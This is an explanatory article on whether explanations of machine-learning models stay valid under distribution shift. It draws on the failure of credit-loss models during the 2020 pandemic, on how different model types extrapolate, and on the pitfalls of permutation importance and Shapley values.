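# Can explanations of a model be validated for inputs outside its training data when the data shift over time?

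## What is being validated, and where does the training data end?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples how to turn an input, such as the state of the economy, into an output, such as a forecast of loan losses. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to read directly, so developers supply explanations, which are human-readable accounts of why a model gives its outputs. An explanation can be a list of how much each input feature contributed, a plot, a simple rule or a description of an internal mechanism.

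Developers build and check a model and its explanation on data they already have, but the model then runs on data that arrive later. The later data may differ from the earlier data, which is called distribution shift, or drift when it happens over time. Some new inputs may fall in ranges that the training data did not cover. Someone may trust the model this year because of an explanation that was right last year, so it matters whether the explanation still holds for the new inputs.

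### Credit-loss models in 2020

Banks set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, and they use models to estimate how much they need. Models for consumer loans commonly use the unemployment rate as an input. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) described a link between unemployment and defaults so steady that when unemployment rose, a similar rise in defaults a few months later was "a safe bet".

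US unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in February 2020, the lowest rate in half a century, to 14.7 per cent in April. Beach (2020), in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*, reported that April's rate was the highest, and the rise from March the largest in one month, in a series that goes back to 1948. The previous post-war record was 10.8 per cent, in November 1982 (PYMNTS, *Jobless Rate Hits 14.7 Pct; 20.5M Nonfarm Jobs Lost*). April's figure was probably too low, because the official survey counted many people on pandemic lay-off as employed but absent from work. Beach estimated that classifying them correctly would have added almost 5 percentage points.

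In the first half of 2020, US unemployment left the range of a typical training sample. In the data tables of the Federal Reserve's *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (2021), the quarterly national rate peaks at 9.9 per cent in late 2009. Models trained on state data have a wider range, but still not wide enough. Canals-Cerdá (2026), in *Model Risk Under CECL*, found state rates mostly between 3 and 7 per cent in 2001–07 and between 6 and 12 per cent in 2009–11. In the first half of 2020 they ran from 2.2 to 28.5 per cent, with the maximum in Nevada in April. The severe scenario that the Federal Reserve published that February, to test whether large banks could survive a deep recession, peaked at 10 per cent. By June, its *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) had added three scenarios with peaks between 15.6 and 19.5 per cent. Projected loan losses were almost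 $560 billion in one of them and just over $700 billion in another. These scenarios were hypothetical, not forecasts, and ABA Banking Journal (2020) noted that they left out government support.

How an ordinary loss model behaved is easiest to see in a small one. Engelmann, in *Modeling credit risk in the presence of central bank and government intervention*, fitted this equation to US mortgage data from 2000 to 2019:

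Φ⁻¹(default rate) = −2.4905 + 0.0949 × unemployment − 0.0212 × house-price growth

Both inputs are percentages from the previous quarter. Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which maps a share between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale so that a straight-line equation can fit it. The equation matched past data well. Its forecasts for 2020 are below.

| Quarter of 2020 | Forecast default rate (%) | Observed default rate (%) |
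|---|---|---|
| First | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| Second | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Third | 8.91 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 3.70 | 0.65 |

Richer models also overpredicted defaults. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) predicted mortgage defaults from local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles. The predicted rate peaked at 6.8 per cent, while the actual rate averaged below 2 per cent, leaving 1.5 to 2.5 million defaults "missing". Canals-Cerdá tested a model of car loans using the actual path of unemployment, so errors in the economic forecast could not explain the result. The model still projected a dramatic rise in defaults that did not occur.

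Aid almost certainly kept unemployment from leading to more defaults. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package with cash payments, larger unemployment benefits and a right to forbearance (a pause in repayments) on federally backed mortgages. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021), in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, point out that most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned, whereas benefits replace about 40 per cent of lost income in a typical recession. Between March and April total personal income rose by 12 per cent, although income without government transfers fell by 6 per cent. Forbearance involved far less money, but Cherry and colleagues count more than 70 million people with paused loans by May 2021, and $86 billion in missed payments. Private lenders granted part of this relief voluntarily. It is uncertain how much of the effect on defaults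 came from cash and how much from forbearance, because Cherry and colleagues rely partly on a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and Dettling and Lambie-Hanson describe their own estimates as correlations.

Banks responded by using judgement to adjust their models' output. Canals-Cerdá read the public filings of ten large US banks and found heavy use of these adjustments, called "overlays". The *Newsletter on Covid-19 related credit risk issues* (2022) from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, describes "sizeable judgment-based adjustments" across countries. Some of these guarded against the opposite mistake, that a model would underestimate risk because delinquencies were low during the aid period. By the fourth quarter of 2020, the fear of loan losses had largely passed. US banks' new provisions for losses fell to $3.5 billion, the lowest since 1995 according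 to ABA Banking Journal (2021). Commercial banks wrote off $49.8 billion over the whole year, compared with $46.4 billion in 2019, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*.

### Inside the range, outside the data

The support of the training data is the region of input space that the data cover, including combinations of feature values. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those drawn from the training distribution, for example because it lies outside the support. A national unemployment rate of 14.7 per cent is easy to recognise as out-of-distribution for a model trained on data from 2000 to 2019, because it exceeds the highest rate in the sample.

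Comparing each input separately with its range in the training data can miss a new combination of inputs. Engelmann's equation forecast the fourth quarter of 2020 from unemployment and house prices in the third. Unemployment averaged about 9 per cent, a level also found in the sample for 2009, and house prices were rising, as they had in many of the sample years. But high unemployment had come with falling house prices in the Great Recession of 2007–09, and now it came with a boom. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson cite a rise in house prices of 6.7 per cent between February and October 2020. This new combination does not itself explain the bad forecast, since rising house prices lower the equation's output and so brought it closer to the true value. The larger fault was that the equation had no term for aid. Still, checking the range of each input would have given no warning that the forecast would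 be more than five times too high.

A point can be within the range of every feature and still lie outside the support of the training data. With two features, the ranges form a rectangle, but the data may fill only a diagonal band inside it, leaving corners empty. This problem grows quickly as features are added. Engelmann's sample has 80 quarters. If each feature is divided into ten bands, two features give 100 cells, of which the sample can occupy at most 80. Three features give 1,000 cells, of which at least 920 are empty. With dozens of features, almost every cell is empty, and whether a point counts as inside the support depends on how close its nearest neighbour is required to be.

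Two kinds of shift need separate names. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each correct answer y is for that input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, more borrowers may live in places with high unemployment, while a given level of unemployment still goes with the same default rate. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Federal Reserve tables show such a change between early 2009, when unemployment was 8.3 per cent and the mortgage delinquency rate was 8.2 per cent, and August 2020, when unemployment was 8.6 per cent but the delinquency rate was 1.5 per cent.

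Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends partly on which inputs the model includes. Canals-Cerdá writes the pre-pandemic model, in slightly simplified notation, as y = f(s, m) + ε, where s describes the loans, m the economy and ε the unpredictable remainder. The pandemic required y = h(s, m, g) + ε, where g is government assistance. If a modeller leaves g out, the relation between unemployment and default no longer holds, which is concept shift. If g is included, h might have stayed the same throughout, and 2020 would then be a covariate shift to values of g that nobody had recorded. The second description would have been little help at the time, because a model cannot learn the effect of a programme that is absent from all its data. deRitis makes the same diagnosis, explaining that borrowers stop paying when they lose income and that unemployment had only ever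 been a proxy for lost income.

The correct answer for an input is its label. Labels often arrive months later, or never. Canals-Cerdá records whether a car loan defaults within nine quarters, so the labels for loans made today will not be complete for more than two years. Labels can also change their meaning. Under the CARES Act, a lender could not report a loan in forbearance as delinquent if the borrower had been up to date when the relief began. The share of mortgage borrowers who were delinquent, in forbearance or both rose from 5.7 per cent in February 2020 to 10.8 per cent in May, and followed unemployment much as delinquency used to. The change in recording therefore explains part of the break between reported delinquency and unemployment, but not all of it, since Cherry and colleagues found that more than a fifth of borrowers in forbearance went on making full payments.

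### Three claims in one word

A toy model with invented numbers helps clarify what it means for an explanation to be valid. The model predicts the monthly default rate on a set of loans from the unemployment rate alone. Its training data cover months in which unemployment was between 4 and 10 per cent. Over that range, the predicted default rate rises linearly from 1 to 4 per cent, and the explanation is that each extra percentage point of unemployment adds half a percentage point to the prediction. Unemployment then rises to 14 per cent, which is outside the training range.

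Someone who calls the explanation valid could be making any of three claims:

1. It describes how the model produced this one output.
2. A summary drawn from past inputs also describes the model on new inputs.
3. The relation it describes holds in the world.

The claim about one output concerns faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. Suppose unemployment is 8 per cent and the toy model predicts a default rate of 3 per cent. The explanation attributes 2 of those 3 points to unemployment being 4 points above its lowest training value. We can check this by running the model at 8 per cent and again at 4 per cent to see whether the output drops from 3 to 1. The comparison value is part of the claim, because a comparison with 7 per cent would give a different and equally correct number.

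That check does not use labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that it should not. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A test that uses correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done, but explanations must cover wrong predictions too. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

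Engelmann's third-quarter forecast is the reverse case, in which the explanation is faithful but the prediction is bad. Changing unemployment from about 13 per cent back to 4, with house prices held fixed, lowers the equation's forecast from 8.9 per cent to about 1.4. Unemployment was therefore the reason for the high forecast, even though the forecast was wrong by a factor of nine.

Testing whether the half-point rule holds as a general summary, including for new inputs, requires a different set of runs. At 14 per cent unemployment, the rule implies a prediction of 6 per cent. The rule holds for that input if the toy model also returns 6. If the model returns 4, its predictions have levelled off at the edge of its training data and the rule no longer describes it. This test does not require waiting for borrowers to default, because the model can be run on any input one can construct.

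Even a fully transparent model can fail this test. With house-price growth held at 4 per cent in Engelmann's equation, each extra point of unemployment adds about 0.6 points to the forecast on average when unemployment is between 4 and 10 per cent, but 1.6 points when it rises from 13 to 14 per cent. A bank that had summarised the equation by its average slope on past data would have misdescribed its own model for the spring of 2020, and could have found this out in February with a simple calculation.

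The runs require access to the model, and the tester has to choose values for all the other inputs, a choice that may alter the result. Each run settles the question only for the input it used, and agreement on past inputs, however close, does not guarantee agreement on new ones. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies, and they suggest asking in which regions of input space it is faithful enough to use. That seems the right way to frame the question for a model in drifting conditions.

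The loss models of 2020 failed on the claim about the world, and running them more often would not have tested that claim. Validating it requires labels from the new conditions, or an independent reason to think that the relation will persist there. In February 2020 nobody had a record of how borrowers behave when unemployment is at 14.7 per cent and the government is adding $600 a week to unemployment benefit. That June, the Federal Reserve warned that government action might produce an unusual relation between the economy and credit losses. Economic reasoning could justify that doubt but could not establish how large the effect would be. Engelmann concludes that a modeller can correct for intervention only once its effect has shown up in a few quarters of defaults.

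Even then, a good match with the labels can mislead. Engelmann also fitted a model that predicts defaults mainly from the previous quarter's defaults, with no unemployment term. It did far better in 2020, forecasting a default rate of 1.16 per cent for the third quarter when the observed rate was 0.96. Yet when Engelmann gave it a scenario with a fall in house prices like that of 2007–09 and even higher unemployment, it predicted a default rate of little more than 3 per cent, barely above the long-run average. The model had done well in 2020 because aid kept defaults low from one quarter to the next, and it would have missed the rise in defaults if the aid had suddenly stopped.

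## Why can tests on past data not settle what a model does on new ranges?

Developers usually test a model on past cases that they kept out of its training. Such a test covers only the inputs that occur in those cases. Two models with nearly the same outputs on those inputs will get nearly the same score, even if their outputs differ widely on other inputs. The scores are therefore no reason to prefer either model for inputs outside the tested range.

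### Three models with the same record

Suppose three models predict the default rate on a set of loans from the unemployment rate u, both in per cent. All the training and test data come from months when u was between 4 and 10.

- The line is 1 + 0.4u.
- The tree has steps one point wide. On each step it returns the line's value at the middle of the step, and above its last step, from 9 to 10, it stays flat.
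- The curve is the line plus 0.02(u − 4)(u − 10).

| Unemployment (%) | Line | Tree | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 8.1 |

Between 4 and 10, the tree and the curve are never more than 0.2 points from the line. Suppose the line is the true relationship, and actual default rates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On a large test set, the root-mean-square error would be 0.50 points for the line, 0.51 for the tree and 0.52 for the curve. If the scatter is independent from month to month, the gap between the curve's error and the line's would take about 19 years of monthly data to reach twice its standard error.

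Waiting 19 years would rule out this curve, but not every alternative. A model could equal the line exactly up to u = 10 and then continue with a different slope, s. At u = 15 it would return 5 + 5s, which can be any number, depending on s. No amount of data from between 4 and 10 could count against this model.

The three models also share an explanation. A straight line fitted to any of them between 4 and 10 rises by about 0.4 points for each point of unemployment. But when unemployment goes from 15 to 16, the predicted default rate rises by 0.4 points on the line, not at all on the tree and by 0.74 points on the curve. Running the models at 15 and 16 would show this difference, but not which model is closest to the true default rate.

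### How different kinds of model extrapolate

A model's behavior outside the range of its data depends heavily on how it is built. A linear model continues at the same slope. If its output is then transformed, as in Engelmann's mortgage equation, the continuation is straight only on the transformed scale and can rise steeply on the original scale.

A decision tree sorts inputs into cells by a series of splits and returns one constant for each cell, typically the average outcome of the training cases in it. Beyond the outermost split, every input falls into the same cell, so the output stops changing. Random forests average many trees and boosted models add them up, so their outputs flatten out too. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) adds that such trees often become overconfident under shift. Fitting a line inside each cell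 lets a tree continue a trend, but the trend may be wrong and the output does not show this. The paper instead uses a Gaussian process in each cell, a statistical model whose margin of error widens with distance from the data. The Gaussian process's prediction gradually takes over as inputs move away from the cell's training cases.

Neural networks are harder to predict. A network consists of layers of simple units, and its predictions on new ranges depend heavily on the function that each unit applies to its input. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction out from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but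 ordinary networks behaved similarly in their experiments. Outside the training range, straight lines accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions.

Extrapolating in a straight line can be correct. Xu and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, their idealised network recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training data were much larger when one input had been constant throughout training, even though the true relation was linear. Emergency aid to borrowers, for example, was nearly constant before 2020.

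In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three kinds of unit on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. All of them fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, a ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge, so at x = 6 it would return about 27 instead of 36. The network of sigmoid units, which saturate at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network of GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in the transformers behind current language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

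Training, as well as architecture, affects what a network does on new ranges. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks with different widths and random starting points. The outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides of the training range, while the output of the other levelled off on the left. Large networks with many inputs may behave differently again. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues in which predictions on eight sets of shifted data moved towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. This failure may be more dangerous than unlimited growth, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling prediction than an extreme one.

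### One recipe, many models

The odd GELU network is a small example of underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. The model a developer gets may depend on a choice nobody thought about, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

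The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the number of days they remain infectious. At the start of an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5 per cent. In their simulations, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

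They found milder versions of this in models of practical size. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, trained on far more images, also varied much more on some kinds of degraded image than on clean ones.

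Two medical examples involved less artificial shifts. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, though the comparison used only 287 photographs from that type of camera. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, which differed in which of several closely correlated genetic variants they used. The scores did about equally well on British test data, but the rank correlation between their performance on those data and on people from other backgrounds was only 0.135.

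These experiments date from 2020, so the size of the gaps is poor evidence about current systems. The same phenomenon appears in more recent work, which produced 270 small transformers that behave alike in training but differently outside it.

### Is extrapolation to blame?

When a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, extrapolation is the obvious explanation. Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, tested it against two other explanations in shipping, where engineering provides a benchmark for fuel use. The power a ship's main engine must deliver rises with the cube of speed, but a slower ship takes longer to arrive, so fuel for a given route rises with roughly the square of speed. A 10 per cent cut in speed should then save about 19 per cent of main-engine fuel, if engine efficiency stays constant.

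One study matched hourly ship-tracking data with the annual fuel use that ships report under EU rules, giving 2,443 annual records for individual dry bulk carriers and 1,036 for container ships. The models were trained on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested on data from 2021. For dry bulk carriers, the official engineering formula overestimated total fuel use by 6.5 per cent, while every model fitted to the data came within a few per cent of the reported total.

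Next they changed all speeds at sea by between −20 and +10 per cent, with distances fixed, and recomputed each model's prediction. Predictions from models with no engineering formula built in hardly changed, and a few of these models predicted lower fuel use at higher speeds. The difference matters for policy. With fuel at $600 a tonne and carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, slowing dry bulk carriers by 5 or 10 per cent pays for itself according to the engineering formula but loses money according to the models whose predictions hardly changed.

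Tree-based models' predictions go flat outside their training data. To isolate that effect, Kasahara and colleagues replaced reported fuel use with the formula's own output, which made the formula true by construction and removed measurement error. Most of the flatness disappeared. The tree-based models departed from the benchmark only towards the ends of the range, boosted trees most of all. The changes in speed also had not moved the inputs very far. They measured each ship-year's distance from the training data, allowing for correlations between inputs, and set a threshold that 5 per cent of the observed ship-years exceed. For the flexible models' inputs, 10 per cent exceeded it after a 20 per cent cut in speed, and still 5 per cent after a 10 per cent increase.

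Measurement error did not explain the flatness either. In simulations, independent errors of 15 per cent in each ship's drag and engine terms left the response at the benchmark. Errors correlated with speed did flatten it, but only if operators adjusted speed to their ship's efficiency about four times as strongly as an outside estimate suggests. Even then, the flattening had the wrong pattern.

The remaining possible explanation was the nonlinearity of the engineering equation, because a regression that kept the equation but estimated its coefficients freely also lost most of the response. When the engine load at which efficiency peaks was held fixed, the regression recovered the response. But the freely estimated coefficients were statistically inconsistent with that restriction, so the data did not support it. None of the three explanations fully accounts for the failures.

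The size of the flexible models' error is also uncertain, because the benchmark is an assumption and nobody observed the same ships at the altered speeds. When Kasahara and colleagues held out the fastest or slowest quarter of dry bulk ship-years, the flexible models predicted fuel use considerably better than models that kept the formula's response to speed. But fast and slow ships differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show what happens when a given ship slows down.

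Extrapolation probably matters more when the inputs are far from the training data. The study also trained models on one type of ship and tested them on the other, which put at least 90 per cent of the new ship-years past the distance threshold for the flexible models. Those models did worst in this test, while versions of the engineering formula with two adjustable numbers stayed within a few per cent. In the speed experiment, by contrast, a good score on a held-out year did not settle the effect of speed even for inputs that looked ordinary.

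### What unlabelled data leave open

New inputs usually arrive before their labels, and in general we cannot work out a model's accuracy from the inputs alone. An example with two hypothetical worlds proves this.

Suppose a model predicts whether a region's default rate will exceed 4 per cent. In the past data, unemployment was between 4 and 10 per cent, and the model was always right. In the new data, unemployment is above 12 per cent in every region, and the model always predicts yes. The past data fit two possible worlds. In world A, every region's default rate exceeds 4 per cent once unemployment passes 10 per cent. In world B, the government replaces lost wages once unemployment passes 10 per cent, and default rates stay below 4 per cent.

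The past data and the new inputs are identical in the two worlds, so any method that estimates accuracy from them must return the same number, a, in both. True accuracy is 1 in world A and 0 in world B, so the estimate is off by 1 − a in world A and by a in world B. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. More past data or unlabelled data would not help. Knowing that the shift is a covariate shift would not help either, because each world has a single fixed relation between unemployment and default.

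Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose someone knows the full past distribution of inputs and labels, and the full distribution of new inputs. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, plus any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible P(y|x) for the new data. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

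The ambiguity can also arise within the range of past data. Garg and colleagues show this by comparing covariate shift with label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the inputs typical of each label do not. As an invented example, suppose 20 per cent of past borrowers defaulted. Of those who defaulted, 80 per cent had earlier made a late payment, compared with 10 per cent of those who repaid. The model predicts default for anyone with a late payment. The share of borrowers with a late payment then rises from 24 to 45 per cent.

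| What stayed the same | New default rate | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of default among late payers and among others (covariate shift) | 33% | 82% |
| The frequency of late payment among defaulters and among repayers (label shift) | 50% | 85% |

The unlabelled data fit both rows equally well. A method that is right about one must be wrong about the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an older result about learning a good predictor, rather than measuring the accuracy of an existing one. The learner has labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. Covariate shift does not guarantee success, even if the old and new inputs have similar distributions or some model in the learner's chosen class has low error on both. If only one of these two conditions is added, then for any learning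 method and any sample sizes, there is a situation in which the method has at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the new inputs. The two conditions together are sufficient, and covariate shift then adds nothing.

The construction for similar inputs alternates old and new points on a fine grid. The two sets can be arbitrarily close together but share no points. Every old point has the label 0, while the new points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1.

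These are all worst-case results, so they do not imply that estimates of accuracy are usually bad. Estimators that add assumptions can do well when those assumptions hold. These results also do not affect checks of faithfulness, which need no labels.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

The most common assumption is covariate shift in which every new input lies within the support of the past data. A developer can then reweight past cases by how much more or less common their inputs have become. Suppose a model errs on 5 per cent of cases from regions with low unemployment and 20 per cent of cases from regions with high unemployment. If cases from high-unemployment regions grow from half of the total to four-fifths, the expected error rate rises from 12.5 to 17 per cent.

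Unlabelled data can roughly test the overlap, but only new labels can test whether the relation is unchanged. In the three-model example, there are no past cases at 15 per cent unemployment to reweight, so the method cannot be used there. Even with overlap, a great deal of data may be needed. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Label shift can be partly tested. In the late-payment example, a share of late-paying borrowers above 80 per cent or below 10 per cent would refute it, but any share in between is consistent with it.

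Assuming smoothness, a limit on how fast the true relation can change, gives a range of possible values outside the support. Suppose the true default rate is 5 per cent at u = 10 and changes by at most 0.6 points for each point of unemployment. At u = 15 it must then lie between 2 and 8 per cent, which rules out the curve's prediction of 8.1 but allows both the line's 7.0 and the tree's 4.8. Past data can refute such a limit if they contain a steeper stretch, but they cannot confirm it for higher unemployment. If the curve were correct, its slope would never exceed 0.52 in the past data and would exceed 0.6 only once unemployment passed 12.

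Known physical or causal structure can give much more precise answers. Rocha and colleagues point out that this works only if the model can express the true relation exactly and the data determine that relation's details. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven.

Kasahara and colleagues imposed structure by withholding the ship's speed from the flexible component that corrects the engineering formula, so the response to speed stays exactly as in the formula. The correction carries over to new speeds only if the component's inputs relate to fuel use in the same way at those speeds. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify this outside the training data.

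Other kinds of evidence can sometimes support the structure. Epidemiologists don't have to infer both β and D from early case counts. As D'Amour and colleagues note, they can estimate how long people stay infectious (D) from studies of infected patients, and transmission (β) from data on social contacts. Lenders could similarly use records of household income and missed payments to test deRitis's explanation that borrowers stop paying when they lose income. These records can test the link at ordinary levels of unemployment, but applying it at 15 per cent would still assume that it holds when millions of people lose their jobs at once.

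## What do the usual explanation methods show where data are missing?

Many explanation methods change some features of a past case, run the model on the altered case and record how the output changes. If the features are correlated, the altered case may combine values that have never occurred together. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output outside the support of its training data, where models with equally good test scores can disagree.

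Suppose a lender's past data contain only two kinds of quarter, in equal numbers. In good quarters, unemployment was 4 per cent and house prices rose by 5 per cent. In bad quarters, unemployment was 10 per cent and house prices fell by 5 per cent. Three invented models predict the default rate as a percentage.

| Unemployment | House prices | In past data? | Unemployment-only model | Both-needed model | Either-enough model |
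|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +5% | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | −5% | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | +5% | No | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4% | −5% | No | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The unemployment-only model does not use house prices. The both-needed model predicts a high default rate only when unemployment is high and house prices are falling, while the either-enough model predicts one when either condition holds. All three fit the past data equally well, but their predictions differ when unemployment is high and house prices are rising, as happened in 2020.

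### Plots and shuffled columns

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it for unemployment, an analyst sets unemployment to 4 per cent in every past quarter, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this at other values gives a curve:

PD(u) = (1/N) × Σ f(u, other features of case i)

Here f is the model and the sum runs over all N past cases. A related plot has a separate line for each case instead of the average.

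At 10 per cent unemployment, the both-needed model's curve is at 3 per cent, but the model returned 5 per cent in every past quarter with that much unemployment. The 3 per cent is the average of 5 per cent from the bad quarters and 1 per cent from good quarters whose unemployment rate was artificially set to 10 per cent.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are randomly shuffled among the cases. If the three models were exactly right about every past quarter, shuffling unemployment would raise the mean squared error by 8 for the unemployment-only model and by 4 for each of the others. All of that increase comes from shuffled quarters whose combination of feature values never occurred, because a shuffled quarter that matches a real one adds no error.

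*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model's predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch measured the resulting distortion in simulated data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every kind of model. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above features 3 to 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models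 still ranked the features correctly.

A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on feature 1, but feature 2 was closely correlated with it, so the data formed a diagonal band. Inside the band, the forest's predictions did not depend on feature 2. In the empty corners, each tree's prediction was an average of training cases from one end of the band or the other, so the forest's output also varied with feature 2. Shuffling feature 2 moved many cases into those corners, which made it look important even though it was irrelevant. When 100 neural networks were trained on the same data, they disagreed much more in the corners than in the band. Linear models extrapolated correctly because the true relation was linear.

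The size of the effect varies. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. Correlation again inflated the importance of features 1 and 2 in the forests, but hardly at all in the neural networks.

### Shapley values and the features left out

A Shapley value divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. For feature i out of n, it is

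φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S keep their actual values. The fraction weights each term so that φᵢ is the average change in output when feature i is added, across all possible orders of adding the features. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts.

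A model cannot run with features missing, so something has to fill the gaps. Independent filling draws the absent features from past cases without regard to the features kept. Conditional filling draws them only from cases that share the values kept. In symbols, with E for an average over the data:

- Independent: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

The literature also calls independent filling "interventional", "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional filling "observational" or "on-manifold".

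The unemployment-only model predicts 5 for a bad quarter. Its average prediction is 3, so the two contributions must add up to 2.

| Features kept | v, independent filling | v, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Unemployment (10%) | 5 | 5 |
| House prices (−5%) | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

With two features, the two orders each have weight ½. Under independent filling, the attribution is ½(5 − 3) + ½(5 − 3) = 2 for unemployment and 0 for house prices. Under conditional filling, it is ½(5 − 3) + ½(5 − 5) = 1 for unemployment and 1 for house prices, although the model never uses house prices. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example with this structure to argue against conditional filling.

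For the both-needed and either-enough models, both kinds of filling give 1 and 1. Conditional filling therefore cannot tell any of the three models apart. More generally, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that conditional values are the same for any two models that agree on the data. They count this as an advantage, but it makes conditional values useless for finding out how a model treats new combinations. Independent filling separates the unemployment-only model from the other two, but not the both-needed model from the either-enough model. Those two also have identical Shapley values in good quarters, yet when unemployment is high and house prices are rising, the both-needed model predicts a default rate of 1 per cent and the either-enough model predicts 5 per cent.

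Frye and colleagues built a test to show that independent filling can produce wrong explanations even for a model that makes no mistakes. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the five reversed features received the five largest Shapley values.

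With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the noise was minimal, and two thirds when its standard deviation was 0.15. Conditional filling had a far lower error rate at every noise level. Independent filling often combined features from a "0" point with features from a "1" point, which created new outliers during the calculation. But the conditional method had an unusual advantage, because Frye and colleagues had generated the data and so knew the conditional distributions exactly.

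Real data can produce much stranger values. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interactions between pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 entries. The regression explained about 92 per cent of the variance in held-out prices, more than their neural network or random forest did. For one entry with a predicted price of $6,000, the Shapley value for property tax was $448,000. The calculation had run the model on combinations of feature values for which it predicted prices as low as −$1 million.

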